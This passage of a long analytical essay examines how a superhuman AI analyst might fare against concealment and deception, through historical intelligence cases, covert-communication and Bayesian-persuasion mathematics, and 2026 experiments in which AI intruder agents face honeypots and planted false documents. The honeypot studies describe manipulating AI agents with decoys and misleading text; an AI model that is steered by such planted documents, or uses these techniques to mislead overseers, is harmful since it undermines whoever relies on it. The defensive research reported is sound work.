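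Most public information about this dispute comes from the side that won it. That side also mistakenly told the navy that the Alfa could dive below the reach of American weapons. Later Russian accounts put its maximum depth at around 400 metres, about the same as for Soviet submarines with steel hulls. A titanium hull can let a submarine dive deeper, or it can save weight so that the submarine goes faster, and the shiny hull sections would have looked the same either way.

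### A beam weapon that turned out to be a rocket

Major General George Keegan, the head of US Air Force intelligence until January 1977, also spent years collecting clues while experts doubted him, but he was wrong. Aviation Week (1977) supported him with an editorial on a Soviet beam weapon "capable of neutralizing the entire United States ballistic missile force". The main evidence came from a site south of Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Keegan believed that the Soviets were testing a machine there that would hit incoming warheads with charged particles moving at almost the speed of light.

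After foreigners toured the site in September 1992, it became clear that the Soviets had used it to test reactors for a nuclear rocket. Such a rocket heats hydrogen in a reactor and drives it out through a nozzle. Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, sets the two explanations side by side:

| What the Americans saw | Explanation as a beam weapon | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long, with concrete walls 10 feet thick | Housing for a particle accelerator | Housing for reactor tests |
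| Steel spheres about 18 metres across, in holes cut through granite | Containers to capture the energy of nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Railway tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for the tubes that carried the beam | Propellant for the rocket reactors |
| Rings of sensors around the building | Instruments to track the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Waste gas from beam tests | Rocket exhaust |

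*Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977) reports that Keegan's team predicted the tests would release hydrogen that early-warning satellites could detect, and that the satellites then detected seven such events from November 1975 onward. The prediction's success counted against explanations that involved no hydrogen, but it didn't favour a beam weapon over a rocket, because rocket tests also release hydrogen.

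The sceptics had about 20 other explanations. Robinson mentions a test site for supersonic ramjets, a type of jet engine, and one for commercial nuclear reactors. The Air Force was satisfied that it had disproved each of them. But the list apparently lacked the right explanation, just as the earlier list of eight sites had left out the ninth. Pike found no indication that anyone had proposed a nuclear rocket. The sceptics had come close, since a nuclear rocket combines a reactor with a jet of hot gas. They had some excuse for missing it, because the Soviets had announced no such program and had no obvious use for one, and the United States had abandoned its own before the Soviet tests began.

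A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much one missing explanation can matter. The evidence in this calculation is the spheres, the tank cars and the flames together.

| Explanation | Assumed prior | Assumed probability of the evidence | Posterior | Posterior if nobody thinks of a rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam weapon | 5% | 2% | 3% | 53% |
| Nuclear rocket | 5% | 60% | 94% | not considered |
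| All others | 90% | 0.1% | 3% | 47% |

The evidence is 20 times as likely (2/0.1) if the program is a beam weapon than if one of the other explanations is true. An analyst who compares only those would give the beam weapon a probability of 53 per cent. But the evidence is 30 times as likely (60/2) if the program is a rocket than if it is a beam weapon. Adding the rocket to the list cuts the probability of a beam weapon to 3 per cent, although the analyst has seen no new evidence.

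American analysts could therefore probably have identified the site from the evidence they already had, if someone had thought of a rocket. A superhuman analyst probably would have thought of it, since the United States had spent years trying to build such a rocket itself.

A rocket also explained all the hydrogen at once, whereas the beam weapon needed a separate assumption for almost every observation. Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made this objection at the time. The Air Force's physicists had argued that the Soviets had succeeded in seven areas of physics, all necessary for the weapon. If each success were independent and 80 per cent likely, the chance of all seven would be 21 per cent.

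Physicists had other reasons to doubt that the weapon would work. *Charged Particle Beam* (1977), a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter article, quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who argued that the beam would need to be at least a thousand times more accurate than a nuclear interceptor, because a beam a few centimetres wide has to hit the warhead, while an interceptor can destroy one from kilometres away. The earth's magnetic field would also bend the beam. These were strong arguments against a working missile defence, but they didn't establish what the building was for, because governments sometimes spend heavily on weapons that never work. The United States had itself abandoned a particle beam weapon project called Seesaw.

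One American physicist complained to Robinson that many of his colleagues assumed the Soviets could not succeed where Americans had failed. Similar reasoning about titanium had misled the experts on the Alfa. Expert disbelief was wrong about the submarine but right about the beam, so an analyst could not have judged both cases correctly by always trusting it or always dismissing it.

The CIA's panel of nuclear advisers handled the uncertainty fairly well. By Robinson's account, it found no technical errors in the Air Force's work and agreed that the Soviets were making a huge effort in the relevant technologies, but it would not accept the Air Force's conclusions about the site. The agency kept calling the site "unidentified research and development facility three", which left room for an explanation nobody had yet suggested.

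The CIA paper *The Soviet Space Nuclear Power Program* (1991), secret at the time, dates the first nearly full-scale tests of Soviet nuclear rocket fuel to 1975, the year the satellites first picked up hydrogen. But Pike points out that the Americans reported more tests around 1976 than the Soviet dates seem to allow, and that it is unclear how the satellites could have detected the hydrogen. Some of the evidence may have been wrong. Keegan was not completely wrong about the site, because Soviet scientists also used one of its reactors for laser experiments.

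### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Americans missed most of the Soviet biological weapons program while they were arguing about a weapon that did not exist. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also made vaccines and medicines.

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected that a military laboratory in the city had leaked anthrax spores into the air. Either could have caused a cluster of anthrax deaths. Farm animals in the region did sometimes catch the disease, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the Soviet account in the 1980s, found it plausible.

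The two explanations could be tested by finding out where the victims had been, because infected meat would harm people wherever they ate it, while spores from a laboratory would harm only those downwind. In the early 1990s a team led by Meselson interviewed survivors and victims' families and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, 2 April 1979. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Two local pathologists had also secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

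That evidence had existed since 1979, but it was in Sverdlovsk. The Americans who suspected a leak were right, though they had only fragmentary reports. No analyst in Washington could have drawn the map from those reports, because they did not include each victim's location on 2 April.

Even the map would not have shown how large the program was. The treaty allows research on defences against biological weapons, and a small laboratory doing this research could have had an accident. Later estimates of how much anthrax escaped range from less than a gram to several kilograms. Western governments learned the true scale mainly from people who had worked in the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. They described a program with tens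 of thousands of employees.

Satellites had photographed some of the sites, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. A superhuman analyst might have noticed subtler signs, such as a medicine factory that sold too little medicine for the number of people it employed, or institutes full of microbiologists who hardly ever published. It is unclear whether Western files contained enough such evidence to reveal the size of the program.

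### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Missing one secret program can make analysts too ready to infer another. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come much closer to a nuclear weapon than Western analysts had believed. It was reasonable for the analysts to consider secret Iraqi programs more likely after that.

In 2002, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq "has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists three of the agencies' reasons: Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had hidden them before, and had repeatedly obstructed inspectors. After the 2003 invasion, American forces found no evidence of the supposed programs.

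The main physical evidence for a nuclear program was an Iraqi attempt to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets.

Some of the facts cited in favour of centrifuges were about as likely if the tubes were for rockets. Iraq tried to buy them secretly, but international sanctions barred it from importing such tubes for any purpose. It insisted on very precise dimensions, but an engineer might also have insisted on them to make rockets fly straight.

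The tubes' dimensions were more useful. The tubes were 81 millimetres across, the same as those in a rocket that Iraq already made, and their walls were much thicker than any known centrifuge design required. Iraq could have used them in centrifuges only after a lot of extra work. The Energy Department's specialists and the State Department's analysts had this evidence in 2002 and reached the right answer, but most other agencies sided with the CIA. A superhuman analyst would therefore have helped only if officials had believed it.

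Correctly identifying the tubes as rocket parts did not settle whether Iraq had a nuclear program, because a country with such a program may also buy parts for rockets. The Energy Department agreed with the CIA that Iraq was restarting its program, even though it rejected the most important physical evidence for that conclusion.

Chemical and biological weapons posed a harder problem. Iraq had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991 and could not fully document the destruction. A government hiding old weapons would also have been unable to account for them, so the gaps in Iraq's accounts were almost no help in choosing between the two explanations. Analysts relied instead on what they already believed. Even an excellent reasoner might have thought in October 2002 that Iraq probably still had some of these weapons, but it should not have been as confident as the agencies were. It should also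 have grown less confident over the following months, as inspectors returned to Iraq and failed to find any.

### The missing papers on fission

The American analysts explained the lack of direct evidence in Iraq by assuming that Iraq was hiding it. Sixty years earlier, a Soviet physicist had correctly made a similar inference about the United States.

In 1940 Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split, or undergo fission, without any outside cause. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the best-known fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. In April he wrote to Stalin that this silence was a sign of work on an atomic bomb abroad.

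Silence is evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. If one physicist in ten stops publishing each year for personal reasons, the chance that six particular physicists all stop in the same year is one in a million, provided their reasons are unrelated. In 1942 many physicists had the same reason to stop, because they had left their usual research to work on radar and other military projects. The war would have reduced publication in every branch of physics, whereas secrecy about a bomb would have affected fission most. A reader could have tested for secrecy by comparing publication on fission with publication on subjects of no military interest. An AI could make the same comparison today for every field of science at once.

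Even this test could not have ruled out that physicists were withholding papers on their own initiative, without a bomb program. American physicists had begun to withhold fission papers in 1940 because they feared helping Germany, more than a year before their government committed itself to building a bomb. If the government had decided against a bomb, the same papers might still have been missing. The missing papers showed that American physicists thought fission could matter in the war, but they were much weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon.

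Flerov's conclusion was correct, since the American project was under way by the time he wrote. He had used only a university library to reach a conclusion similar to that of Soviet spies, who had already reported on British plans for a bomb. It is hard to say how much his letter influenced Stalin.

### More explanations can mean less certainty

A superhuman analyst may disappoint a government that wants clearer answers, because thinking of more explanations can make an analyst less sure which one is right. Suppose a human knows of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well and were equally likely at the start, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. A machine then finds three more that are just as good, which reduces the probability of each to 20 per cent. The machine's answer is less definite but better, because the human was wrong to rule out the other three.

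When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, an analyst can only favour one based on how likely each was before the evidence came in. A superhuman analyst could base those prior probabilities on the whole history of secret programs, including how often suspicious buildings turned out to be harmless. That should make the analyst right more often. The history would be less useful for a weapon that no country had built before, since there would be few earlier cases to learn from.

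A current dispute about a Russian satellite may be an example of such a tie. American officials believe that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) asks how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up carries a warhead. Tracking its orbit would not help, because at that height a satellite follows almost the same path whatever it carries. A detector flown close enough to pick up radiation might settle the question. Without such evidence, even a perfect analyst of the tracking data would have to guess from what it knew about Russia's plans and past behaviour.

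## Concealment and deception by the adversary

Some American analysts mistook a Soviet rocket site near Semipalatinsk for a beam weapon, though as far as anyone knows the Soviets did not design it to look like one. An adversary with its own AI could create such confusion deliberately. Two mathematical results show how much it could achieve even against an analyst who makes no mistakes, and both also show limits on what it could achieve.

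### Messages hidden in noise

Encryption hides the content of a message, but a rival can still notice that someone sent it. A sender can avoid this by making the signal so faint that a listener can't distinguish it from ordinary radio noise. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) showed that the number of bits a sender can transmit this way is at most proportional to √n, where n is the number of times the sender uses a noisy channel to transmit one value.

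The square root comes from the way noise adds up. Suppose the listener totals the energy received over n uses. A signal of power P raises the expected total by nP, but noise alone makes the total vary by an amount proportional to √n. To stay within that variation, the sender has to reduce P in proportion to 1/√n. A very faint signal carries information in proportion to its power, so n uses carry an amount proportional to n × 1/√n = √n.

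This limit on detection holds for every method of analysis, including any that a superhuman AI might invent. If α is the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a real transmission, the sender can guarantee that

α + β ≥ 1 − ε

for any small ε it chooses. A listener who ignored the radio and guessed would score exactly 1. If ε is 0.1 and a transmission is as likely as not, the best possible listener is right at most 55 per cent of the time.

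*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many bits a sender can hide. If the listener and the intended receiver face equally strong noise, the sender can hide about 200 bits in a million uses of the channel at that level of safety, and about 2,000 bits in a hundred million. Sending the positions of all 200 missiles in the American MX plan, which amount to 905 bits, would take about 20 million uses, or 20 seconds on a link with a million uses per second.

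If a sender lets the message grow faster than √n, eventually either the listener will almost certainly detect the signal or the receiver will be unable to decode it.

The theorem assumes that the noise is random, with a bell-shaped distribution, and that the listener can't eliminate it. The sender and receiver must have agreed on a secret code beforehand, although the listener may know everything else about their system. The theorem also assumes that the listener only listens and doesn't jam the channel. The sender needs to know the minimum noise the listener could have. Otherwise the sender has to be more cautious, and the number of bits they can safely send grows more slowly than √n.

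A sender can hide many more bits if the listener doesn't know how strong the noise normally is, because a faint signal may then look like ordinary variation. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists this as one of the conditions that can allow the number of hidden bits to grow in proportion to n. Another is a friendly jammer that adds random noise.

Better analysis can help a listener detect hidden radio messages, but only up to a point. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a listener who first subtracts all the public radio traffic from what the antenna picks up. The number of bits a sender can hide is proportional to the remaining noise, which is the receiver's own noise plus any error in the subtraction. Suppose the error is three times as strong as the receiver's noise. An AI that modelled the public traffic perfectly would cut the number of bits the sender can hide to a quarter. To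 cut it further, the listener would need a quieter receiver.

Similar arithmetic works against a hider that can't reduce its signal. The extra heat from a secret plant would add up over many readings, like the slight differences between real and simulated MX launchers.

### Persuading a perfect analyst

Some adversaries want their rivals to notice their weapons, or to believe in weapons that don't exist. In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how someone can influence a perfectly rational audience by choosing in advance what it will learn, which they called Bayesian persuasion. Their example was a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers also apply to missile sites.

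Suppose a hider has 100 sites, 30 of which hold missiles, and the finder treats a site as armed if the probability that it holds missiles is at least 50 per cent. Without further evidence, that probability is 30 per cent for every site, so the finder treats none of them as armed. The hider then posts guards at all 30 armed sites and at 30 of the 70 empty ones, chosen at random. The finder knows this rule but not which of the guarded sites are armed.

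| | Guarded | Unguarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed sites | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Empty sites | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Probability that such a site is armed | 50% | 0% | 30% |

The finder treats all 60 guarded sites as armed, although only 30 are. (At a probability of exactly 50 per cent, the finder might treat a guarded site as either armed or empty, but guarding one fewer empty site would raise the probability above 50 per cent.) The finder has made no error of reasoning, and a superhuman analyst with the same evidence would assign the same probabilities.

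No rule can make the finder treat more than 60 per cent of the sites as armed. The finder's probabilities, averaged over all the sites, must equal the prior of 30 per cent. If the finder treats a share s of the sites as armed, each with a probability of at least 50 per cent, then 0.5 × s can't exceed 0.3, so s can't exceed 0.6. A finder who required a probability of at least 90 per cent would treat at most a third of the sites as armed.

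The guards give the finder about 0.28 bits of true information per site but don't improve its decisions. The finder was wrong about the 30 armed sites before the guards appeared and is wrong about 30 empty sites afterward.

The result depends on the hider being unable to break its own rule. If it could decide site by site, it would guard all the empty sites too. The finder would expect this and ignore the guards, so the probability for every site would return to 30 per cent and the finder would again treat none as armed. A promise would not solve the problem, because the finder would know that the hider had a reason to break it. A visible shortage of guards might solve it, because the guards remain informative if the finder can verify that the hider has only enough for 60 sites. Cheap decoys run by AI could remove such a shortage and make a weak state's bluff less convincing.

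The theorem doesn't cover deliberate ambiguity of the kind some people attribute to Saddam Hussein, because such ambiguity follows no rule that outsiders can check. A hider with a secret rule can do better than 60 per cent if the finder guesses the rule wrongly. For example, if the hider guards all 100 sites, a finder who believes that only armed sites have guards will treat them all as armed. A better analyst might avoid this mistake about the hider's behaviour by studying its earlier deceptions.

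### Fog-of-war machines

Geist argues that nobody can compute a complete picture of a battlefield. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) also argue that AI could help hiders at least as much as it helps finders. They imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and the placement of real equipment.

An adversary could use a pair of AI systems, one that produces fakes and one that tries to detect them, each improving in response to the other. People have used this method to make photographs of imaginary faces, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could also imitate the signals that sensors pick up from important military targets. The adversary could also use AI to produce data that no one can interpret, which could keep the side searching for those targets from acting even if it believes nothing false.

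A finder needs genuine launchers for comparison to recognise a fake one. The hider can keep genuine examples scarce, or add the flaws of a fake to its genuine signals. Both tactics move the likelihood ratio between a real launcher and a decoy closer to 1. The hider can also train its AI on complete records of its own forces.

Geist and Blumenthal warn that wrong assumptions will mislead even a superintelligent AI. That is true, but a superintelligent AI would probably consider more alternatives before settling on an assumption.

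Geist and Blumenthal argue that deception, though useful, has not dominated war because people planned it haphazardly. British planners in the Second World War convinced the Germans that the Allies would land near Calais instead of in Normandy, but they worked like students preparing a hoax. Commanders were also reluctant to spend resources on a trick that might fail, since a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than none. AI could make the planning more systematic, but it would do less to reduce the risk of failure, because the hider still can't be sure how the enemy will interpret a decoy.

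The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. It recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report's version of the fog-of-war machine would also move troops when no satellite was overhead and deliberately reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. The report is not independent support for Geist, because he is one of its seven authors. It describes its assessment as preliminary.

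Other writers expect the side searching for hidden weapons to win. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who thinks that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of huge amounts of data, are making mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear strategy, suggests that AI will combine many kinds of sensor to produce a "synergistic effect". James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear weapons, expects the hunt for mobile missiles to become faster, cheaper and more effective. Lin also cites writers who say AI could learn the routines that determine where a rival sends its launchers.

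Lin thinks it absurd that a nuclear state would do nothing while its forces became easier to find. When radar exposed bombers, air forces responded by jamming it, releasing clouds of metal strips and flying low. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects AI to make hiding harder and decoys therefore more valuable. Armies already seem to be preparing for both changes. Defense One (2025) reports that a Chinese drone regiment added real and fake targets to its training in August 2023, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study examined how underwater drones could ignore acoustic decoys.

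States might not feel safe even if concealment beats detection. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, summarises Geist's view that the fog of war could allow nuclear deterrence to hold, since no state could count on finding all of a rival's weapons. But Geist and Blumenthal also expect a "more jittery world", in which states can't tell how strong their rivals are and have reason to doubt even honest attempts at openness.

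### AI agents among decoys

The closest experiments come from computer security. Defenders (the hiders in this case) have long set up honeypots, which are decoy computers or services that no legitimate user needs. In 2026, researchers tested how AI agents acting as intruders (the finders) deal with them.

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, ran the same AI agents with and without guidance on how to interpret known signs of a honeypot. Across 1,544 reports, the agents with guidance correctly identified 97 per cent of the honeypots and mistook a real service for a honeypot 0.7 per cent of the time. The agents without guidance identified 19 per cent of the honeypots. The signs appeared about equally often in both groups, so the agents without guidance had nearly all the evidence they needed but did not recognise what it meant.

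That strongly supports the view that reasoners leave evidence unused, but the extra guidance also contained valuable information from years of published research on the flaws of particular honeypots. No such research would exist for a new kind of decoy that a government had built and shown to nobody, although the decoy might have flaws of its own.

Experiments disagree about whether decoys can protect the real target. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small AI model a computer service with a serious security flaw, and the model stole the protected records in all 20 trials. After Ghifiardi repaired the flaw, the model failed in all 20, so adding a decoy password to the repaired service could not improve protection. The decoy did expose the intruder in 19 of 20 trials. In an earlier exploratory run, a somewhat larger model ignored the decoys because a real password was easy to get.

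Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports a much larger effect on the intruder's success, though Tracebit sells decoys and so had an interest in the outcome. In its tests, which left the real weaknesses open, seven AI models reached at least one of their goals in 70 of 71 runs without the new deceptions and in 13 of 70 with all nine. These results do not really contradict Ghifiardi's, because once repairs had cut the thefts to zero, there was nothing left for a decoy to prevent. A state hiding missiles is closer to Tracebit's case, because it can't remove the missiles it wants to protect.

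Tracebit's most effective trick was a false document that described the real targets as decoys. With this document alone, four of the models reached a goal in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents believed the document and left easy targets untouched. But one of the seven models, Astra, still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs against all nine deceptions together. Tracebit has also found more capable models harder to deceive, so a trick that works on today's weaker models may not work on a superhuman one.

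Warnings about decoys have also had puzzling effects. In an earlier study by Tracebit, simply telling an agent that there might be decoys made it much less likely to take over the system completely. In the *Rouxii* experiment, telling agents about decoys made them much better at spotting them. Bayes' rule may explain the difference. A vague warning raises the prior probability that any target is fake, which also deters the agent from attacking real targets, while a list of telltale signs lets it tell real targets from decoys.

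*Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes another test, in which researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models the same 174 descriptions of computer systems. The models fell for the traps about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Suspicion seemed to make little difference, since a model that identified a trap in its reasoning usually chose to attack it anyway. Decoys distract human intruders from real targets, but they hardly distracted the models, which were also better than people at finding the real weaknesses (77 per cent to 44). Each model gave a single answer without tools or memory, so the test may not show how an agent would behave over a longer operation.

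Except in the Horizon3.ai test, the agents could interact with a decoy and see how it responded, which an analyst looking at satellite photographs can't do. Network defenders also want intruders to interact with decoys, because doing so reveals the intruders. A state that hides missiles gains nothing comparable when a rival's satellite photographs a decoy.

### Keeping the story straight

The finder's best reply is to compare many kinds of evidence. A decoy launcher that looks right in a photograph must also look right on radar, give off the right heat, leave the right tracks and exchange the right radio messages. Let X be whether an object is a launcher or a decoy, and let E₁ and E₂ be the evidence from two sensors. The information they provide together is

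I(X; E₁, E₂) = I(X; E₁) + I(X; E₂ | E₁).

The last term is the information the second sensor adds to what the first has shown. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if, given the first sensor's reading, every possible reading from the second is as likely for a launcher as for a decoy. Any difference in those probabilities therefore gives the analyst some information about which is which.

Suppose a hider puts out 900 decoys to protect 100 launchers. Each decoy fools any one sensor 70 per cent of the time, and real launchers always look real. If the sensors' errors are independent, the decoys soon become much less useful:

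| Number of different sensors | Decoys that fool them all | Probability that an object passing every test is a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 630 | 14% |
| 5 | 151 | 40% |
| 10 | 25 | 80% |

With ten sensors, the finder still can't tell which 25 of the remaining 125 objects are decoys, but an attacker could aim at all 125. To prevent this, the hider can build decoys that resemble real launchers to many sensors at once, for example by using the same truck, though these cost more. The hider can also make the real launchers look a little wrong, which Geist and Blumenthal recommend for radio signals. If half the launchers fail at least one test, an attacker who aims only at objects that pass will miss 50 of them.

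An early study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), examined attempts to hide objects from military AI using inputs designed to make it overlook them. It concluded that many such attacks were impractical because the hider would have to know too much about the system, and that combining several kinds of sensor would weaken them further. But it also noted that ordinary concealment was often cheaper and more effective.

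Later work has concentrated on those ordinary methods. The fog-of-war machine in RAND's 2026 report relies on decoys, fake radio traffic and good timing, none of which requires knowing how the finder's software works. AI analysts that can read can also be deceived by false documents, as several of Tracebit's agents were. This would not have worked on the 2022 systems that looked for tanks in photographs. An AI that reads everything a rival publishes will also read whatever the rival has planted there, so it will have to check what it reads against evidence that is harder to fake.

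Checking consistency over time can also expose a decoy. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides if a computer is a honeypot partly by checking whether its responses stay consistent from one command to the next. *AgentSnare* (2026) argues that fixed decoys become less effective against advanced agents as the agents explore, so decoys need to adapt. But each adaptation has to agree with everything the decoy has already shown, so the hider has more to keep track of as time passes.

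A short deception is easier to keep up for the same reason. The British had to mislead the Germans about the 1944 landings for a matter of months. A state that wanted to fake part of its missile force for decades would also have to fake the fuel deliveries, repairs, training exercises and crew rotations. If it did all this convincingly, the fake missiles might cost almost as much as real ones.

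## Choosing what to observe next

A finder who cannot answer a question with the evidence in hand may be able to collect more. Each new observation can raise the limit that the data processing inequality sets on what the finder can infer, and a better reasoner may know which observation to make.

### The value of a question

An analyst can calculate how much to expect from an observation before making it. If X is the hidden fact and A is the answer, the expected information is

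H(X) − Σ P(a) H(X | A = a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This expected drop in uncertainty is the mutual information between the answer and the hidden fact, which was 0.13 bits for one sensor reading in the eight-site example.

If a yes-or-no question always gets a correct answer, its expected information depends only on q, the probability that the answer will be "yes":

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

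This reaches its maximum of one bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A question with a 1 per cent chance of a "yes" yields only 0.08 bits on average. Twenty questions that each split the remaining possibilities in half can identify one possibility among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, whereas checking them one at a time would take about half a million questions on average. Errors increase the number of questions needed, as they did for the eight sites.

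AI can already choose questions well in a simple setting. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), people and language models played a version of the board game Battleship in which they could ask about the hidden ships in ordinary language. A computer can turn such a question into a short program and run it on many possible arrangements of the ships to see how evenly the answers divide. A method based on this sampling raised the expected information per question by up to 0.227 bits, to 94.2 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

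In the game, the other player has to answer and the ships stay where they are. A finder can't count on either, and can ask only what a sensor or an informant can answer. Learning whether the launcher is somewhere in a particular set of half a million squares would be very informative, but it may take thousands of photographs.

### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, American U-2 spy planes flew the length of Cuba twice a month. On 29 August one of them photographed a site for anti-aircraft missiles of the type that had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. John McCone, the head of the CIA, suspected they were meant to stop the Americans from seeing nuclear missiles arrive. Nearly everyone else thought Moscow would not risk sending nuclear missiles to Cuba, and a formal intelligence estimate repeated that view on 19 September.

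Holland's *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (2005) describes how the United States had by then stopped looking at the places that mattered. On 9 September a U-2 with a Taiwan-based pilot disappeared over mainland China. The next day Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, persuaded a White House meeting to replace the month's remaining flight across Cuba with four cautious ones. Two would stay offshore, and two would briefly cross parts of the centre and east. The CIA cancelled flights if forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud, so the last of the four did not fly until 7 October. It passed near missile sites in central Cuba, but the photo interpreters saw none, presumably because the camera viewed them at an angle.

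The length of the gap depends on how it is measured. Brenner gives 38 days without U-2 flights over Cuba, which matches the interval between the last long overflight, on 5 September, and the flight of 14 October. The shorter flights took place during that interval, however. Nobody photographed the area around San Cristóbal, in the west, for 45 days, but recognisable missile equipment arrived there only on 17 or 18 September, so the restrictions delayed the discovery by four weeks at most.

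The CIA also had a message dated 7 September in which a Cuban agent described "very secret and important work", apparently involving missiles, in the mountains near San Cristóbal, and gave coordinates. Two refugees had seen large missiles heading west from Havana. CIA officers combined these reports and marked the area on a map. However, refugees had been reporting missiles in Cuba since before there were any. Clark (2021) describes how Soviet intelligence took advantage of this by passing accurate details to émigré groups that American analysts distrusted, so that true reports would seem as unreliable as the earlier ones.

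Reports too weak to settle a question can still help an analyst decide where to look. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 5 per cent chance of missiles near San Cristóbal and expected clear photographs from a flight to settle the matter. The expected information from the flight would be 0.29 bits. If the three reports together were five times as likely with missiles there as without, the probability would rise to 21 per cent and the expected information to 0.74 bits. Officials who were mistakenly sure that there were no missiles expected to learn little from a flight, so it seemed less worthwhile to them. Expected information also doesn't measure the stakes, and even a 5 per cent chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba might have justified a dangerous flight.

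On 14 October a U-2 took 928 photographs in six minutes over western Cuba, and the next day interpreters found medium-range missiles in them. According to Heitchue (2022), the Soviets had made no attempt to hide the sites from the air, which helps explain why one flight was enough. President Kennedy asked repeatedly where the warheads were, but interpreters could not tell from the same cameras' photographs and guessed that they were near the port of Mariel. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* later found that this was wrong, using the raw film and interviews with former Soviet officers. The film may therefore have held clues that the interpreters missed, but the interviews were evidence they did not have.

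A superhuman analyst might have connected the reports sooner and explained why the cautious flights revealed so little about the west. But McCone had been warning of missiles since August, and on 4 October he complained to a White House committee that nobody had photographed western Cuba for over a month. Approval for one short flight there came five days later. Bad weather and the need to train an air force pilot on the CIA's version of the plane delayed the flight another five days. Holland points out that if the Americans had discovered the missiles a week to ten days later, some would already have seemed ready to fire.

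### Measuring explosions through the earth

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, starting in 1976. An underground test has no visible fireball like the one G. I. Taylor used to estimate the yield of the first atomic bomb, so each side measured how much the other's tests shook the ground.

This took two steps, as van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). Seismologists first calculated the explosion's magnitude from its P waves, the compression waves that reach a distant station first:

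m = log₁₀(A/T) + C,

where A is the size of the recorded wave, T is the duration of one cycle and C corrects for distance. After averaging the results from many stations, they converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. For large tests in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95,

where Y is the yield in kilotons.

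The Nevada formula greatly overestimates the yield of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the P waves' energy, while the colder rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more of it through, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. A test in Alaska had revealed this kind of error in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion. To allow for the difference, analysts have to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before they use the formula. The size of the correction matters a great deal, as these estimates for a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2 show:

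| Correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (the US government's choice in 1977) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's estimate) | 173 kilotons |

P-wave magnitudes alone cannot show which correction is right, because a large bomb under rock that absorbs the waves can produce the same magnitude as a smaller one under rock that transmits them. More stations do not help, because averaging reduces only random errors. Using different kinds of wave reduces random errors further. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of two, together they are accurate to within a factor of 2^(1/√Z), which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. But an error in the correction would remain.

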